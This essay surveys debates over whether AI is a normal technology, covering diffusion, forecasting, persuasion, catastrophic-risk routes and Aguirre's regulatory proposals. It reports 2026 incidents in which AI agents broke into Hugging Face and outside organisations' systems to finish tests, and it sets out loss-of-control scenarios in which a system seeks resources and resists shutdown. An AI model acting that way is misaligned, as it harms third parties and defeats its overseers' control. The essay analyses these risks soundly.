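Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, think that most people have misunderstood what went wrong. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay in the magazine Noema, Archer (2026) argues that the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because it assumes a machine with general intelligence that carries out a command so literally that it ruins everything else. A chess program can be that single-minded because its goal and all its legal moves are fixed in advance. But general intelligence, he argues, includes the ability to notice that a plan has become absurd and to reconsider it. An agent that attacks a company to pass a test lacks this ability, so Archer concludes that the incidents show the limits of AI's generality.

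The essay calls language models "plot extenders" because they continue whatever story their input begins and cannot question it. This description fits some of the evidence well. Mythos 5 had a story in which it was solving a puzzle, and it interpreted one fact after another as part of the puzzle. When asked about the same facts outside that story, it usually gave the right answer.

The contradiction exists only if "general" includes good judgement as well as range, because a machine can handle a very wide range of tasks and still often fail to stop when it should. Hugging Face's engineers had to deal with the same break-in whether the agents were rogue or merely thoughtless. The essay accepts that AI remains risky, so the disagreement is mainly about what kind of failure to guard against.

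The incidents also provide some evidence that models can reconsider. An internal Anthropic model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and wrongly decided that it was a copy. When it realized its mistake, it immediately stopped its attack. Researchers reran the episode from various points, and the model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its restraint may have been chance.

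In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task but found no way to do so. It carried on and broke into outside organisations' systems.

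## The case for treating AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, introduced the most developed argument that AI continues the history of earlier technologies. In it, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count even electricity and the internet as normal, so the argument does not rely on comparing AI to a calculator. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) said that calling AI normal does not mean it is "just like a hammer or a toothbrush", and compared its scale to that of the industrial revolution.

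In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They reject the view that it is like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps far more intelligent than people. They expect its largest effects on the economy and society to take decades, and they think governments should treat it much as they have treated other powerful technologies. They present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

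Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI to change society in ways that nobody could work out from the technology alone, as cars and social media did. They also expect it to bring inequality, as earlier technologies did. AI could therefore be "normal" in their sense and still do most of what a clerk or a translator worries about. Their view mainly rules out a sudden break after which past experience is no guide.

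### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan and Kapoor take their framework from research on how innovations spread. A new capability has to pass through several stages before it changes an economy, and each stage slows it for a different reason. In World Bank slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an AI example for each stage.

| Stage | Electricity | AI | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
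| Invention | The principles of electromagnetism | Large language models | Researchers follow popular ideas |
| Innovation | Motors and appliances | A code editor with AI | Products have to work reliably |
| Early adoption | Factories buy motors | People make simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Owners rearrange their factories | Extreme personalisation | Organisations and laws have to change |

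Invention may be slower than the amount of research suggests. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers tend to crowd around the same ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, which are the basis of today's models. One design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans's study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas are less likely to catch on in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment when it begins to improve itself.

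Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and essayist who helped write the rival forecast *AI 2027*, replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He agrees that there would be no single moment of change, but argues that continuous progress can still be too fast for anyone to keep up with. He adds that AI companies are the least likely to adopt AI slowly, because they face little regulation, know how to use it and already work with their own latest models.

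Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion doesn't depend on invention being slow. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise mainly when people use it, so even if invention were arbitrarily fast, the later stages would still take time. They also argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so a better design can't remove them.

Making a dependable product, for example, can take far longer than finding a method. DeepMind's AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through a feedback loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving supplied better data, but this took more than twenty years because mistakes on real roads can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI can go beyond existing knowledge only by experimenting on people, as with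 new drugs or economic policies.

Alexander objects that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. He argues that if AI needs decades, it is because it learns inefficiently from its data, and he sees no reason why that should always be so. The comparison is a little unfair, since the teenager already has sixteen years of experience moving around in the physical world. It also leaves out the time needed to prove that a skill is safe, which can be longer than the time needed to learn it.

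In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. At the time, there were about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. If a driverless car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering *n* miles without a death would be e^(−*rn*), where *r* is the number of deaths per mile. The chance falls to 5 per cent at 275 million miles, so a company would need to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its car was no more dangerous. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A car that learned faster would need just as many miles to prove its safety. But this limit only slows companies that wait for proof, and people began asking chatbots for medical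 advice without anyone first requiring the chatbots to pass such a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption lags far behind invention where mistakes can do serious harm, and that regulators often enforce the delay. Epic, which sells record systems to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal checks but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor had also listed about fifty uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods.

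Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious buyers. A hospital holds meetings, signs contracts and trains its staff before it uses a sepsis tool, but a doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan without telling anyone. He cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a survey by the American Medical Association, in which about 12 per cent of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot's answer changed a treatment. Still, Alexander has identified a real effect of generality, because a doctor may already have a chatbot for other reasons, whereas somebody has to install a sepsis predictor to do its one job.

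Adopting AI quickly doesn't always put people out of work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 per cent more radiologists than it did then, according to Prospect. Mayo adopted AI aggressively, so although people often cite this as a case of slow diffusion, it is better evidence that a profession can survive the automation of some of its tasks.

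Other obstacles have little to do with how good AI is. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone can see the harm caused by the delay. In law, each side in a dispute may use AI to produce more documents, which creates more work for both sides and does little for society.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their thesis almost tautological, since hardly anyone denies that a technology has to be used before it changes much. Their controversial claim is that better AI can't remove the obstacles to its own adoption. An electric motor could not persuade a factory owner to move the machines or retrain the workforce. AI that could write the new software, train the staff and draft the application to the regulator would speed up some of the steps that slowed the adoption of electricity, though it still could not vote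 in a legislature or make a clinical trial finish early.

### How fast people are taking up AI

The two sides disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now. Anthropic (2025) reported in its Economic Index that 40 per cent of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023, and that AI had reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a company can offer a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. Alexander answers that hours are a poor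 measure of importance, because the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

A popular chart shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Facebook or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call it misleading because a social network is of little use until a person's friends join, and because the chart stops before ChatGPT's growth slowed. The next 100 million users took about a year. But growth then picked up, and in October 2025 OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users.

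Proponents of this view point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day, which shows how slowly people change their habits. But use rose sharply after August 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5 began switching to these models automatically. That rise is harder to fit into a theory of slow diffusion, because it shows that a company can sometimes bypass those habits with a single update.

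*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews the cases for rapid and slow diffusion of AI and calls the current evidence mixed. Those who expect rapid diffusion are mostly thinking of future systems that could learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems, so today's figures can't refute their prediction. Those who expect slow diffusion want to measure how deeply AI enters the economy, which user counts don't show. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people are adopting AI so normally that it is almost boring.

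Narayanan and Kapoor now take seriously the widespread feeling that AI is arriving unusually fast, which they at first dismissed as a cognitive bias. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper, connections improved and websites multiplied. Now a new capability reaches everyone at once, and each person has to decide immediately whether to use it. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster. But the old delay also let early users discover a product's faults before most people had it, and that protection has weakened.

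Slow adoption does not protect people from deliberate attacks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument that AI is a normal technology when it came to jobs, but not when it came to danger. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that they never used slow adoption to dismiss misuse, since an attacker can use AI without first reorganising a company. Their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Slow adoption also does not protect against an agent that escapes its limits during testing, and Kapoor and Narayanan revised their view of that danger after the incidents of 2026.

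### People with tools

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who have their tools. An analyst today can forecast elections better than a hunter-gatherer could because the analyst has polls, statistics and computers, not a better brain. They argue that AI is another such tool, so progress in AI can also raise human ability. In his July keynote, Narayanan looked forward to a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

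They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence, AI far more intelligent than any person, incoherent. They argue that intelligence has no single scale and that society should be concerned with power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Narayanan again argued that AI is continuous with earlier technologies in October, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

Alexander answers with a half-serious 2017 paper that uses the same reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. "Large" could refer to height, weight or volume, and it is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but everyone can see that a jumbo jet is. He thinks a large enough gap in intelligence would be as easy to recognise, even though people may never agree on whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein.

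Counting AI as part of human ability also hides how much the person contributes. For some years after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the program alone. Programs have since improved so much that a player who overrules one usually chooses a worse move. The pair still plays better chess than any unaided human ever did, but only because of the program.

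### Two predictions and how they have fared

To make their view testable, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would rarely leave people as far behind in real life as it has in chess. They expect many tasks to have a high "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody could foresee because it depends on chance, and they think people are already close to that limit. They named two examples:

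- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

Alexander agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. He suggests that in 1980 Narayanan and Kapoor would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters", ordinary people with exceptional records, and the website Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's forecasts. Alexander adds that humans evolving on the African savanna faced no special pressure to become good at forecasting contests.

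In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that his criticism mostly doesn't address their position. They had already rejected a biological idea of human ability in a section of the essay, and they ask whether he thinks they would expect a time-travelling savanna-dweller to predict elections. They think forecasting needs little computation compared with chess, so a trained team with simple tools can predict nearly as well as the data allow. They declined to answer him point by point and proposed moderated conversations instead.

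They are right about the savanna. But Alexander's history of forecasting is about improvements in methods and tools, which is how they say human ability grows. That history counts against their belief that today's teams are near the limit. Alexander concedes in a footnote that nobody knows where the limit is, and that forecasters could already be at it.

The Forecasting Research Institute has compared superforecasters with AI models on ForecastBench, a test of questions about events that have not happened yet. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 90 per cent probability to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for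 superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. By extending the trend, it estimated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

Superforecasters fit the prediction's "trained humans" well, and the institute took the median of their answers, so they count as a simple team. The questions fit less well, because many are about things like share prices and the weather. In Metaculus contests in 2024 and early 2025, a team of professional forecasters also beat a team of AI programs. Much better models have appeared since both comparisons, so neither shows who is ahead in December 2026. A draw would not refute the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI would not *meaningfully outperform* people. But if the trend continues well beyond a draw, the prediction will fail.

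*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. Recent evidence counts against this. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat debate champions at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both groups are trained, and an advantage that large is meaningful, but it is less clear that the donors acted against their own self-interest. They lost money, but people who give to charity usually want to help someone, so a donation is a much weaker case than handing one's savings to a swindler. The debate result is even further from what the paper predicted, because a changed opinion is not an action.

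The prediction may therefore still be correct as written, but Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for it looks wrong. They thought people were near the limit of what anyone can achieve by persuasion. AI raised nearly three times as much as professional canvassers, which it could not have done if the canvassers had been near that limit.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The result is reassuring about hidden propaganda in everyday chatbots, but it hardly bears on the prediction, because the study concerns opinions and compares two ways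 of using AI rather than AI with trained people.

The prediction's original wording allowed people only "simple automated tools", which makes it a fairer test than letting them use any AI. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that canvassers could use AI too, and that a canvasser who repeated a chatbot's arguments word for word might well match the chatbot. But if people may use any AI, they can always match it by copying it, so no result could count against the prediction.

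### What the rival forecasters agree on

Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who co-wrote *AI 2027* agreed in a joint statement in *Asterisk* that AI would stop being a normal technology if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. Their shared reason is that when AI takes over a task today, the people who did it can probably switch to another, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at switching too.

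Both sides agree that the usual reason for expecting workers to adapt would fail if AI became capable enough. They disagree about when and how AI might reach that point. Citing Narayanan and Kapoor to show that even strong AGI would be just another tool overstates their position.

*AI 2027*'s three authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. They don't think a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. They say it depends on a system's environment as well as its design, and that the system would have to learn from long experience of real work. Alexander had already suggested that a model could gain experience far more quickly than any employee if it learned efficiently from ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of conversations a day.

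The words "within the next decade" also matter because Narayanan and Kapoor think the break with the past comes from speed as well as ability. If strong AGI came slowly, they think their framework might remain useful along the way, though they decline to predict what would follow. A slower arrival would not leave workers any better jobs to move to, but it would give governments more time to arrange another source of income.

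Forecasts have moved since the statement. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports a November conversation about the chance that rapid self-improvement will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* put the chance above 50 per cent and expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects slower progress, put it at about 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that even a 20 per cent chance requires a serious plan.

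The joint statement described AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool, unable to operate autonomously for long periods. That expectation already looks doubtful, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked for days without anyone directing them, yet nobody would call them better than top humans at virtually everything. The signatories also said that AI might still fail at booking a flight to Paris in 2029, which could easily prove true even if they were wrong about autonomy. An agent that can run for a week but is still unreliable at simple errands fits the description of neither a normal tool nor strong AGI.

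Critics complain that it is hard to say what would prove Narayanan and Kapoor wrong. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts several of their points about benchmarks and slow institutions but objects that they use these points to understate AI's impact. It also notes their admission that they are stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition. The series of devices that each do one more task than the last illustrates why gradual change doesn't show that the result will be familiar.

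They do say, though, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan would also change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. That period is nearly over. Agents have had mixed results on freelance projects and at Epoch AI, so people could reasonably disagree about whether AI has met his condition.

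### A technology like markets and print

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans (who also worked on the citation study) group language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these help people use what other people know. The four researchers reject the choice between seeing AI as a tool and seeing it as an emerging mind.

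A market price condenses the decisions of thousands of strangers into one number, so a baker who sees that flour has become more expensive can use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a strike. A bureaucracy condenses people's lives into categories such as "self-employed" or "disabled", which let officials deal with millions of cases. A language model condenses an enormous amount of writing into a program that can produce more of it. *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) introduces this idea of condensing information with the image of a "lossy JPG", a picture file made smaller by discarding detail.

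Farrell and his co-authors want people to ask what prices, official categories and language models leave out, and who benefits. The price of flour doesn't include the damage done when the mill polluted the river. Official categories fit some people badly, and language models often mishandle non-mainstream varieties of English, as Rodriguez Louro objected. Societies dealt with such problems by building new institutions, such as editors and libel laws for print and deposit insurance for banking.

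Comparing AI with markets also treats it as continuous with earlier technology, but it does little to support the comparison with a power drill, because no individual controls a market the way a person controls a drill. A shopper chooses what to buy but has almost no influence over the price, and a bank run can ruin careful savers who did nothing to cause it. The United States introduced national deposit insurance in 1933, after thousands of banks had failed. If AI resembles markets more than drills, each user may control what they ask for while nobody controls the combined result, and adapting to it may depend on laws passed only after a disaster.

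The comparison fits a model that answers questions better than it fits an agent, which uses what it learned from other people's writing to run commands and send payments. Bureaucracies also act on the world, but through officials who can refuse an order or notice that it makes no sense. A company that replaces such officials with agents also removes the people who might have objected.

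## From a difference in kind to catastrophic risk

A company with no staff who can refuse an order is worrying, but it is a long way from a catastrophe. People often skip several steps when they go from thinking AI is nothing like a calculator to warning that it could kill everyone, or from calling it a tool to concluding that it couldn't.

A technology can cause a catastrophe without being general, autonomous or otherwise different in kind from earlier technology. Nuclear warheads are neither general nor autonomous, yet a war fought with a few hundred of them could kill many millions of people. Nuclear weapons arguably did differ in kind from earlier ones, because no earlier bomb could destroy a city by itself. But the rifles and artillery that killed millions of soldiers in the First World War were improved versions of weapons that armies had used for centuries.

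A difference in kind does not guarantee a catastrophe. An AI system that only answered questions, but answered any question as well as the best expert, could take over so much office work that displaced workers had few other jobs to move to. That would make it different in kind from a calculator. But people would still have to carry out its advice, which might make it manageable. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that nobody should build superhuman general AI, but he would apply lighter rules to a capable, general system that is "passive" in this way.

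Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would be none of these if the survivors could rebuild. They argue that each step from a first failure to one of these outcomes needs its own evidence. If a route to extinction has five steps, and each has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of all five happening is 1 in 32. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who goes straight from "AI is different" to extinction, although 1 in 32 would still be an alarming risk, and there is more than one route.

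### Misuse: supplying an attacker's missing skills

A person who wants to kill thousands of people usually needs help. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, in its chapter "Engineering the future", describes someone who tries to hire a team of chemists to make a new chemical weapon. The money is hard to find, and so are chemists willing to do something plainly illegal and dangerous. An AI system with the same knowledge could replace the team, and if its safeguards failed, it would neither refuse nor call the police.

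Generality is the most important feature here. Aguirre points out in another context that a 20-step task succeeds only about half the time even if each step is 97 per cent reliable. The same arithmetic applies to an attack. An amateur with an 80 per cent chance of getting each of 20 steps right has about a 1.2 per cent chance of completing the plot. A narrow tool that raises one step to 97 per cent increases that chance only to 1.4 per cent, but a general system that raises every step to 97 per cent increases it to 54 per cent. The system needs little autonomy, because the attacker can carry out each step.

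For an attacker to cause a catastrophe with AI's help, the AI must be good at the difficult steps of the attack, and its safeguards must fail. Developers can block dangerous requests to models that run on their own servers, but if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), users can generally remove the safeguards. The attacker must also obtain materials and equipment, and the authorities must fail to stop the attack or contain the harm.

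Sceptics reply that knowledge is seldom the main obstacle. Suppose one of the 20 steps is obtaining a controlled substance, and this succeeds one time in 20 whatever the AI advises. Then the plot has at most a 5 per cent chance of success. This is a strong objection, and it suggests that governments should guard the steps that advice can't make easier.

The objection is weaker if many people try. If the chance of success is fixed at 5 per cent for one step and is 80 per cent for each of the other 19, a hundred independent attempts have about a 7 per cent chance of at least one success. If AI raises the other 19 steps to 97 per cent, that chance is about 94 per cent. Nobody knows the true figures, but the example shows why a physical obstacle that stops most attackers may not be enough to stop them all.

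### Loss of control: an agent that people can't stop

Another route depends mainly on autonomy, combined with a high level of skill. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 got round people's restrictions, but only to finish a test. A catastrophe would require much more:

- The system pursues an aim that conflicts with what people want, and keeps pursuing it for a long time.
- It works out that money, computing power or staying switched on would help it achieve that aim.
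- It has enough access to the outside world to get them.
- People notice too late, or notice but can't stop it.
- The damage is so widespread that people can't recover.

None of this requires the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. It may seek money for the same reason a charity does, because money is useful for almost any purpose. But Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene. Whether a system does so depends on its aims and on the limits people put on it.

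Aguirre thinks people would certainly be unable to stop a superintelligent system. He asks the reader to imagine being the chief executive of a company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast. In one eight-hour day, each employee would do about 20 normal weeks of work. The chief executive could give orders but couldn't follow what happened next. The gap would be far wider with superintelligence, and Aguirre compares a person in charge of it to a fern in charge of General Motors.

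He supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. As he summarizes it, a controller needs as many knobs and dials as the system it controls has ways to vary. He concludes that the impossibility of controlling superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact".

Ashby's law doesn't show that much, because it concerns only what a controller has to counteract to keep a chosen quantity within limits, and most of what a system does may not affect that quantity. A thermostat with one switch can keep a room containing more than a trillion trillion air molecules close to 20 degrees. People might likewise ignore most of an AI system's decisions and control only a few things, such as which bank accounts it can use and whether it is running. The comparison fails if the system works against those controls, which air molecules never do, but Aguirre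 would then need an argument other than Ashby's law to show that AI would resist.

The best objection to this route is therefore that nobody has shown that capable AI will have its own aims and resist people to protect them. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task when it investigated its incidents. Aguirre answers that AI with goals nobody gave it is easy to produce, and that people rarely see such goals in popular products because developers train them out. If so, safety depends on how well that training works, and the incidents of 2026 show that it doesn't yet reliably make agents respect limits.

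Aguirre also describes how people could lose control even if AI doesn't resist them. If a company's rivals use AI advisers that make faster and better decisions, its chief executive has to use one too. The advice keeps turning out to be good, and eventually the chief executive's only job is to click "yes, go ahead".

### Loss of leverage: institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen to whole societies, even if AI never makes a sudden leap in ability and no AI system tries to seize power. Their argument depends on AI's task coverage. Like Voinea and colleagues, they observe that AI can increasingly take over the reasoning that calculators left to people.

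A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and the customer has money mainly because somebody needs their work too. People influence the economy deliberately, through strikes and boycotts, but also simply because it can't run without them. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

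Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI to run its offices and police would need its citizens even less. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going after its followers were ruined.

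Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI to pay everyone an income would replace lost wages but worsen people's loss of influence. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. In a milder version of their scenario, people grow richer while their influence shrinks. In the worst version, AI companies and systems outbid them for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

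This route also needs three extra premises: that AI can do nearly all the work that gives people leverage, including the work of soldiers and officials; that institutions will then stop serving people whose work they don't need; and that people will fail to prevent this while they still can.

The evidence for the premise about institutions is mixed. Norway was a well-established democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and its governments still answer to voters. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich countries pay them pensions. But Norwegians still staff their own ministries and army, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire. Neither case shows how an institution would treat people if it needed none of them.

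In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes the best objection, which is that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, although people have often organised against changes they disliked. Jedlička borrows an image from a history of warfare: technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. He thinks the fear of advanced AI could transform politics before the technology itself does.

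Jedlička is right that people probably wouldn't give up their influence without a fight. But Kulveit and colleagues can reply that people fight with the leverage they already have. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, and a protest frightens a government more when the police might join it. Resistance is therefore much more likely to succeed early, while AI does only part of the work of employees and police. To help people see the change coming, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Jedlička's objection is also only partly reassuring, because the conflicts he expects could do serious damage too.

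### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

Aguirre bases a set of rules on three properties of AI: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He calls autonomy strong if a system can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight. Generality is strong if the system handles a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody trained it for, and can learn new ones. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, or across a broad range of tasks if it is general.

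He argues that the worst dangers arise when all three are high, a combination he says only humans have had until now. A system that lacks one of them leaves people with an advantage, since a narrow system can't do most of the work people do and a passive one doesn't act until they do. The table applies his definitions to four systems, and most of the entries for the first three are his own examples.

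| System | Strong autonomy | Strong generality | Strong intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless car | Yes | No | Debatable |
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-4 as a chatbot | No | Yes | No |
| A leading AI agent in late 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The car's intelligence is debatable because it depends on whether "expert driver" means an ordinary careful driver or a racing champion. The agent is easier to place, because Aguirre already counted o3, a model OpenAI announced in December 2024, as strong in intelligence, and today's agents use much better models and can work for days. By his definitions, these agents already belong in the most dangerous group, even though they fall well short of what he calls full AGI, which does roughly all intellectual work at least as well as experts. The best of them still fails more than half of the freelance projects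 on the Remote Labor Index.

He proposes four main rules:

- Companies would report how much computation they use to train and run large models.
- Governments would cap that computation, at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training and 10²⁰ a second for running a model. If everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds, reaching the training cap would take them about 20 billion years.
- Developers of systems strong in all three properties would be liable for harm even if nobody proved that they were at fault. They could escape this stricter standard by showing that a system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
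- Licences would become harder to get as risk increased. A developer could train a system strong in one property freely, would have to register one strong in two, and would need approval in advance for one strong in all three. Anything above the caps would be illegal unless countries agreed to raise them.

Aguirre thinks governments could enforce the caps because very few companies make advanced AI chips. Manufacturers could design the chips to stop working unless a regulator kept renewing permission. The United States and China would first have to decide separately that they didn't want superintelligence, and then agree on how to check each other.

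The caps would become less effective over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of leading AI models, in five years a company under the cap could build a model that would today take about 100 times the computation the cap allows. He accepts that governments would then have to lower the cap or regulate what models can do.

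His scheme is best suited to preventing loss of control and less suited to preventing misuse. He recognises this in a note suggesting that an expert AI system for virology should face closer scrutiny even if it is narrow and passive. The scheme also does little to preserve people's leverage, because a company could replace its whole staff with fifty specialised systems, none of them strong in all three properties. Keep the Future Human admits that many people would probably lose their jobs over a period of years even if nobody built AGI.

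### Connecting Tool AI to other software

Aguirre wants companies to build Tool AI instead, which he defines more broadly than the people who debated the idea between 2012 and 2019 did. It can be powerful and even act by itself within guaranteed limits, as long as people stay in control. Keep the Future Human compares it to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but is not inherently unsafe in the way that a pet tiger is.

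One of his examples is a "passive oracle", a clever and general system that only answers questions. Suppose a company sells one, and a customer runs it in a loop with a short program that carries out the commands it suggests. The customer hasn't changed the oracle, which still only answers questions, but the oracle and the program together are an agent.

Aguirre partly anticipates this. His rules count a system as passive only if it would remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification", and he notes elsewhere that language models can become agents when someone adds this kind of program. By that standard, the oracle isn't passive. GPT-4 counted as weakly autonomous under his test largely because it was bad at long tasks, not because anything prevented people from connecting it to other software. A model that is good at everything would also be good at choosing commands.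 So a general, highly intelligent and passive system can hardly exist unless someone controls what its users connect it to.

AlphaFold is much more likely to remain a tool. If someone runs it in a loop, it predicts one protein structure after another. An agent could use those predictions in a larger project, but the agent would choose the steps, so regulators would need to examine the agent.

A company can also keep a general model on its own servers and watch for suspicious use, although a program that relays answers to other software may look much like an ordinary customer. For systems that act, *Keep the Future Human* calls for guarantees that give a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers do for other dangerous machines. Ideally, developers would prove mathematically that a person can always shut the system down, but they can currently write such proofs only for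 fairly short programs and simple properties. A proof would also cover only the program it was written for, so a customer who connected the model to a different program would lose the protection.

### AI that improves AI

Machines have long helped people make better machines. Around 1800, the English engineer Henry Maudslay built a lathe that cut very accurate screws, and other engineers used such screws in more accurate lathes. Engineers now use computers to design the next generation of computer chips. AI that helps build better AI may seem to continue this pattern.

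In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpassed even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one, and so on. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

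Maudslay's lathe improved metal cutting, but a person still had to think of the next lathe, so progress could go no faster than engineers could come up with ideas. Good's machine would also do that thinking, so people would no longer set the pace of invention. In that respect, it would differ in kind from a machine tool.

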